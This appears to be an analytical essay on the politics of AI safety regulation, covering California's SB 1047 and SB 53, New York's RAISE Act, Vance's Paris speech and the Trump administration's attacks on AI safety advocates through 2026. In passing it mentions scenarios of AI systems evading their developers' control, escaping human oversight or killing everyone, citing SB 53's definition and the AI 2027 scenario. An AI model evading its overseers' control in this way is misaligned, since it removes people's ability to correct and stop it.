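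OpenAI (2024) objected to regulation at the state level. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the bill's focus on safety but argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks as a national security matter, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's response that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Altman had asked Congress for a licensing requirement, which SB 1047 did not include. A company can consistently support a strict federal law and oppose state ones, but no federal law was likely soon.

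Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that the bill would hurt universities, because companies facing liability for other people's misuse would stop sharing their models and students would lose access to them. She conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, so any harm to universities would be indirect. Her fear was still reasonable, since a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot control what people do with it, and even the final bill required reasonable care about modified copies. Li did not mention in the article that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs.

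### The Democrats in Congress

Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar complaint central to her 7 August letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. She argued that misinformation and discrimination were already hurting people.

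Hanna and Bender had made this distraction argument a year earlier. In a second letter, to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) cited Bender's testimony to Congress as contradicting many of the bill's assumptions. They also cited a paper co-written by Raji to support the claim that AI safety researchers disagree about basic definitions.

Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune reported. Politico had reported that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might one day run against her daughter, but Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

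Wiener (2024) complained in his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with fears out of *Terminator*. He wrote that, whatever one thought of those fears, the bill focused on other dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid. He listed nine other bills then before the Legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election deception and discrimination, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too.

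The year's legislation mostly supports Wiener. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto, so the legislature evidently had time for more immediate harms even though it spent months on catastrophic risk. The discrimination bill on Wiener's list did fail that August, but business groups had opposed it for reasons unrelated to SB 1047.

Lofgren was more persuasive about timing. The tests the bill relied on barely existed, and a developer cannot show that it met a standard nobody has written. Wiener answered that NIST had published a detailed draft, and that a legislature that waits for settled standards will never act. The change to "reasonable care" eased the problem, since that standard depends on what a sensible developer would do with the methods available. For weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed instead controlling the physical tools needed to make them. That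 might work for pathogens, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks.

### Hendrycks and the sponsors' money

Critics of the bill's sponsors focused their attacks on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. In July 2024 Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched with products for testing and securing AI models. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, reported that week that the Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy and that its lobbying arm had "in all but name" written the bill. The site argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create, because the bill required outside audits.

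Hendrycks replied that the bill called for auditors like those at an accounting firm, who check whether a company did what it promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that developers would still need tools like Gray Swan's to produce something for the auditors to check. That was a fair point, and a bill's leading advocate should not own part of a company that might benefit from it. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. His decision to give up the shares rather than drop the bill suggests that he was not backing it for the money.

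Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said that his group gave technical advice on drafting the bill and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. This arrangement was ordinary, since sponsors of all kinds, including industry groups, help draft California bills. The effective altruist money seems to have mattered less in official arguments than in online ones. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Lofgren did not mention it in their letters, nor did Newsom in his veto message.

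### Supporters

Not all of the bill's supporters were known for extinction warnings. Anthropic (2024), which had proposed many of the August changes, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building very large models, said the decision was a tough one but supported the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, urged Newsom to sign. It had gone on strike the year before, partly over digital copies of performers.

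Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed the extinction statement, supported the bill in a letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it created no licensing regime.

The split among companies fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture. OpenAI opposed the bill even though it could easily have paid for audits that a smaller rival might struggle to afford.

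### The veto

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, by 41 to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. By regulating only the most expensive models, the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large one. Meeting this second objection would have narrowed the bill, but meeting the first would have required the Legislature to regulate smaller developers, which many opponents said they feared.

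Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he also asked for rules based on evidence, and contrasted SB 1047 with bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". Twelve days before the veto, at a Salesforce conference, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, much as Lofgren had. Doubts about predictions of catastrophe therefore probably contributed to his decision.

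Lobbying surely mattered too. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" but attacked the bill's provisions on liability, shutdown and customer checks. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, published a coalition letter objecting that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Legislators passed the bill despite much the same campaign, but the veto was Newsom's decision alone. The opposition of Pelosi and the other Democrats may have done more to defeat the bill than the industry's letters, because it let Newsom reject it without appearing to side with business against his own party.

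Many people also expected Newsom to run for president, and a candidate has reason to keep Silicon Valley's donors happy. But ambition could explain almost anything he might have done. If he had signed the bill, commentators could have said that he wanted credit for standing up to technology companies, and he did sign a related bill a year later, when the election was closer.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

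After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, co-led by Li, which reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
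|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
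| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Shutdown ability, yearly audits, checks on computing customers | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, CalCompute | Included | Kept |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) still addresses catastrophic risk. Its definition even includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a more explicit reference to losing control of AI than anything in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, although Newsom had objected to size thresholds in his veto message, so that objection cannot have been decisive unless his working group changed his mind. The new law drops most of SB 1047's legal burden. A developer no longer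 has to satisfy a court that it took reasonable care, and it can release a risky model as long as it has published a framework and followed it.

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no shutdown requirement, but like SB 1047 it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments modelled largely on SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law still required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it created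 a state office to oversee them.

Both governors accepted catastrophic risk as a subject for law but rejected or removed the heaviest duties, which suggests that SB 1047 failed more because of the duties it would have imposed than because of its subject. The comparison is imperfect because AI models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025, and Newsom could present SB 53 as the work of his own experts. A transparency bill might also have failed a year earlier. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law, even though Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks applied to them as much as to SB 1047.

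## Vance's Paris speech and the Trump administration's attacks on doomers

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. On 11 February, Vice President J.D. Vance presented the new administration's policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in England in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Vance alluded to that name and said his subject was "AI opportunity".

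### The Paris speech

In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance lists four aims:

1. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the United States as their partner.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.
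4. AI should create jobs and make American workers more productive.

Vance never mentioned extinction, doomers or effective altruism in the speech. Roughly a fifth of its 2,364 words concern foreign regulation, mostly European, or censorship and bias. He complained about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He attacked the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online content, for policing "so-called misinformation", and the GDPR, its privacy law, for burdening small firms with legal costs. Neither law has much to do with AI catastrophes. The EU's AI Act does cover severe risks from the largest models, but Vance didn't name it.

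Vance's best-known line, that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", comes in a passage about energy. He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He treated worry about safety as a waste of time and did not say what the worriers had got wrong. He disputed only one warning from AI executives, the one about jobs, insisting that AI "will never replace human beings".

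Vance also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a milder version of Andreessen's argument about regulatory capture. Vance added that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" the incumbents, but this was already out of date, since OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 six months earlier.

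Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He conceded that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". The comparison fits the misuse of AI by people, and Vance did promise to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments. It does not cover the warnings from Hinton and Bengio that AI systems could escape human control, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

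Vance's speech was mainly an attack on regulation. The opening depended on earlier warnings about extinction, but most of the speech did not.

Supporters thought the speech marked a larger change. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised a "full-throated rejection" of Europe's cautious style of regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) noted that Vance had put innovation above both regulation and international accords. Deseret News (2025) reported that he refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which Britain also did not sign.

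Governments that had never attacked doomers were also losing interest in AI safety. The French government had dropped "safety" from the summit's name long before Vance arrived. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act in Paris but also promised to cut red tape. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to deal with the risks of AI, a criticism that applied to the hosts as much as to Vance.

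Vance knew the extinction argument better than the speech suggested. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI may escape human control and kill everyone. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. This objection is more serious than his remark about hand-wringing, because a person can make it while accepting that the danger is real.

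### From Anthropic to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Not all Republicans shared the administration's dislike of regulation. In the spring of 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The ban threatened measures like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill without noticing the ban and later said it violated states' rights, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Greene's objection had nothing to do with extinction, so the episode mostly shows that many Republicans were unwilling to let technology companies do as they liked.

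The attacks on named opponents began in earnest that October, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation. The same week, OpenAI's Jason Kwon also questioned the motives of safety groups. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that both men had suggested some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups told him this was an attempt to intimidate critics.

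Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which spares smaller companies. This is a good answer to the charge of regulatory capture, since the law puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Anthropic may still gain from a reputation for caution, but that is an ordinary commercial advantage that doesn't require a law.

In November Sacks widened his criticism from one company to a whole movement, writing that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion persuading them to. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt attributed much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. She called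 the movement top-down, with no real grassroots. As evidence that the spending had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could do enormous good and also posed "unprecedented risks", a view shared by leaders in both parties. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter about effective altruism, pointed out that Weiss-Blatt's map included university laboratories and blogs that used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. He also argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the risks the billionaires talk about.

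Weiss-Blatt was right that a handful of people supplied much of the money. The polling argument is much weaker. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, so the gap was already about as wide more than a year before the extinction statement. Adelstein's point also fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which nearer harms raised concern more than distant ones.

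The Pentagon also quarreled with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, angry that a supplier had refused him, accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). By then, officials were beginning to use "effective altruism" as a general name for whatever they disliked about Anthropic, whether or not it involved predictions of extinction.

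### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Both quotations appear in Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to control the pace of AI development.

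Unlike the 2023 statement, Coxon's warning came with a date, and several people who still worked at the company backed him up.

Trump answered on 14 September with a post calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", comparable to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (reproduced in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He also alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Boak, 2026, *Trump Calls AI Risks a ‘Hoax’*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ.

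Trump was now attacking the prediction itself, which Vance had avoided doing in Paris, but he gave no reason to think it false. He argued instead that China would do nothing to slow its own AI and that data centres were economically valuable. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation because it would profit from it.

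The Pentagon attacked the people warning about AI. An official account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Effective altruism was an easy political target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of its members leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. She argues that officials were using a culture war against the movement to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Her argument is plausible, since talking about hoaxes and ideology let Trump and the Pentagon avoid discussing any particular bill.

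### Who spread the attacks?

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to identify the people behind the online campaign. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, picked out dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and all spiked right after. Johnston found that much of the posting came from accounts connected to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see fears about AI as industry hype.

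Johnston has a side in this dispute, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He searched for accounts that were promoting these attacks, so his sample cannot show how many other people held the same views independently. People who dislike the same thing can also react to the same news on the same day without coordinating.

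Model Republic, which also published Johnston's analysis, provides better evidence of payments in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid, over more than a year, to share articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was disclosed as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

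Critics of the safety movement made the same accusation against it. Wang (2026), in the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION*, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) called Coxon a long-time doomer who had timed his resignation with help from an effective altruist network, but also considered his fear heartfelt. Both sides plainly had money and organisation, but neither Andreessen's funding of Coxon's opponents nor any publicity help Coxon had shows who was right about AI.

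### Congress and the public

Within days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. On 16 September Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts briefed senators at Sanders' invitation.

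Rob Lee, a cybersecurity specialist, complained that nobody from his field was in the room. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee 2026), he also doubted that anyone believed Hinton's figure of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, since nobody was cashing out their retirement savings. The first complaint is fair, but retirement savings are a poor test of belief, because someone with a 90 percent chance of surviving still needs a pension.

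More than a dozen Republicans openly disagreed with Trump, telling the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy worried about "the Terminator risk", that AI systems might become something like an independent species. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Other Republicans sided with Trump, and some dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson noted that an election was 49 days away and said that Trump was only denying that everyone would be dead in ten years.

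These members disagreed on what to do, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) shows. Tillis wanted the industry to draft the first rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that large developers publish their safety plans, and that Congress block state laws on AI development for three years. When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, they cited recent hacking by AI agents, the kind of specific harm Ted Lieu had found missing in 2024. The House passed only a bill about data centres' electricity costs before leaving for a six-week recess.

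The clearest evidence that extinction warnings can backfire comes from an anonymous lawmaker whom Solender describes as a "committee ranking member", which in a Republican Congress means the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee. "I think he's wrong," the member said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the member still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee on it.

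People who speak bluntly to lawmakers about AI danger describe a friendlier reception. ControlAI, a London advocacy group, reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British legislators on extinction risk and that many were willing to support it publicly. By December, more than 100 had endorsed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in June 2025, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that officials respond better to people who state their fears plainly than to people who seem embarrassed by them. Both were reporting on their own work, and Soares was about to publish a book on the subject. Legislators who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who don't, and advocates can easily mistake politeness for agreement. The public endorsements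 are better evidence, though they come from Britain, where the governing party was not calling the danger a hoax. Even sympathisers disagree about tactics, as the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, suggests.

The administration's attacks did not noticeably reassure the public. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She suggests that hostility to AI grew after officials started attacking effective altruism. The attacks may not have caused this, since Coxon's posts and weeks of news coverage reached people at the same time. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year.

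Vance's remarks that month were less consistent than Trump's. In mid-September he told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop, according to Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026). Two weeks later, after a White House meeting with technology executives, he complained of "doomerism". He said many Americans thought of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and "that's just not gonna happen". But he called cyberattacks the most obvious danger of the most advanced models, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), and accepted that careful regulation "can actually make us safer". For now, he preferred to rely on competition and existing product liability law.

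Liability can work for a faulty product, or for a model that helps hackers rob a bank, because the victims can sue. It works less well if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, and not at all after an extinction, because no one would be alive to sue. Vance's approach therefore depends on his being right about Skynet, and he gave no argument for that.
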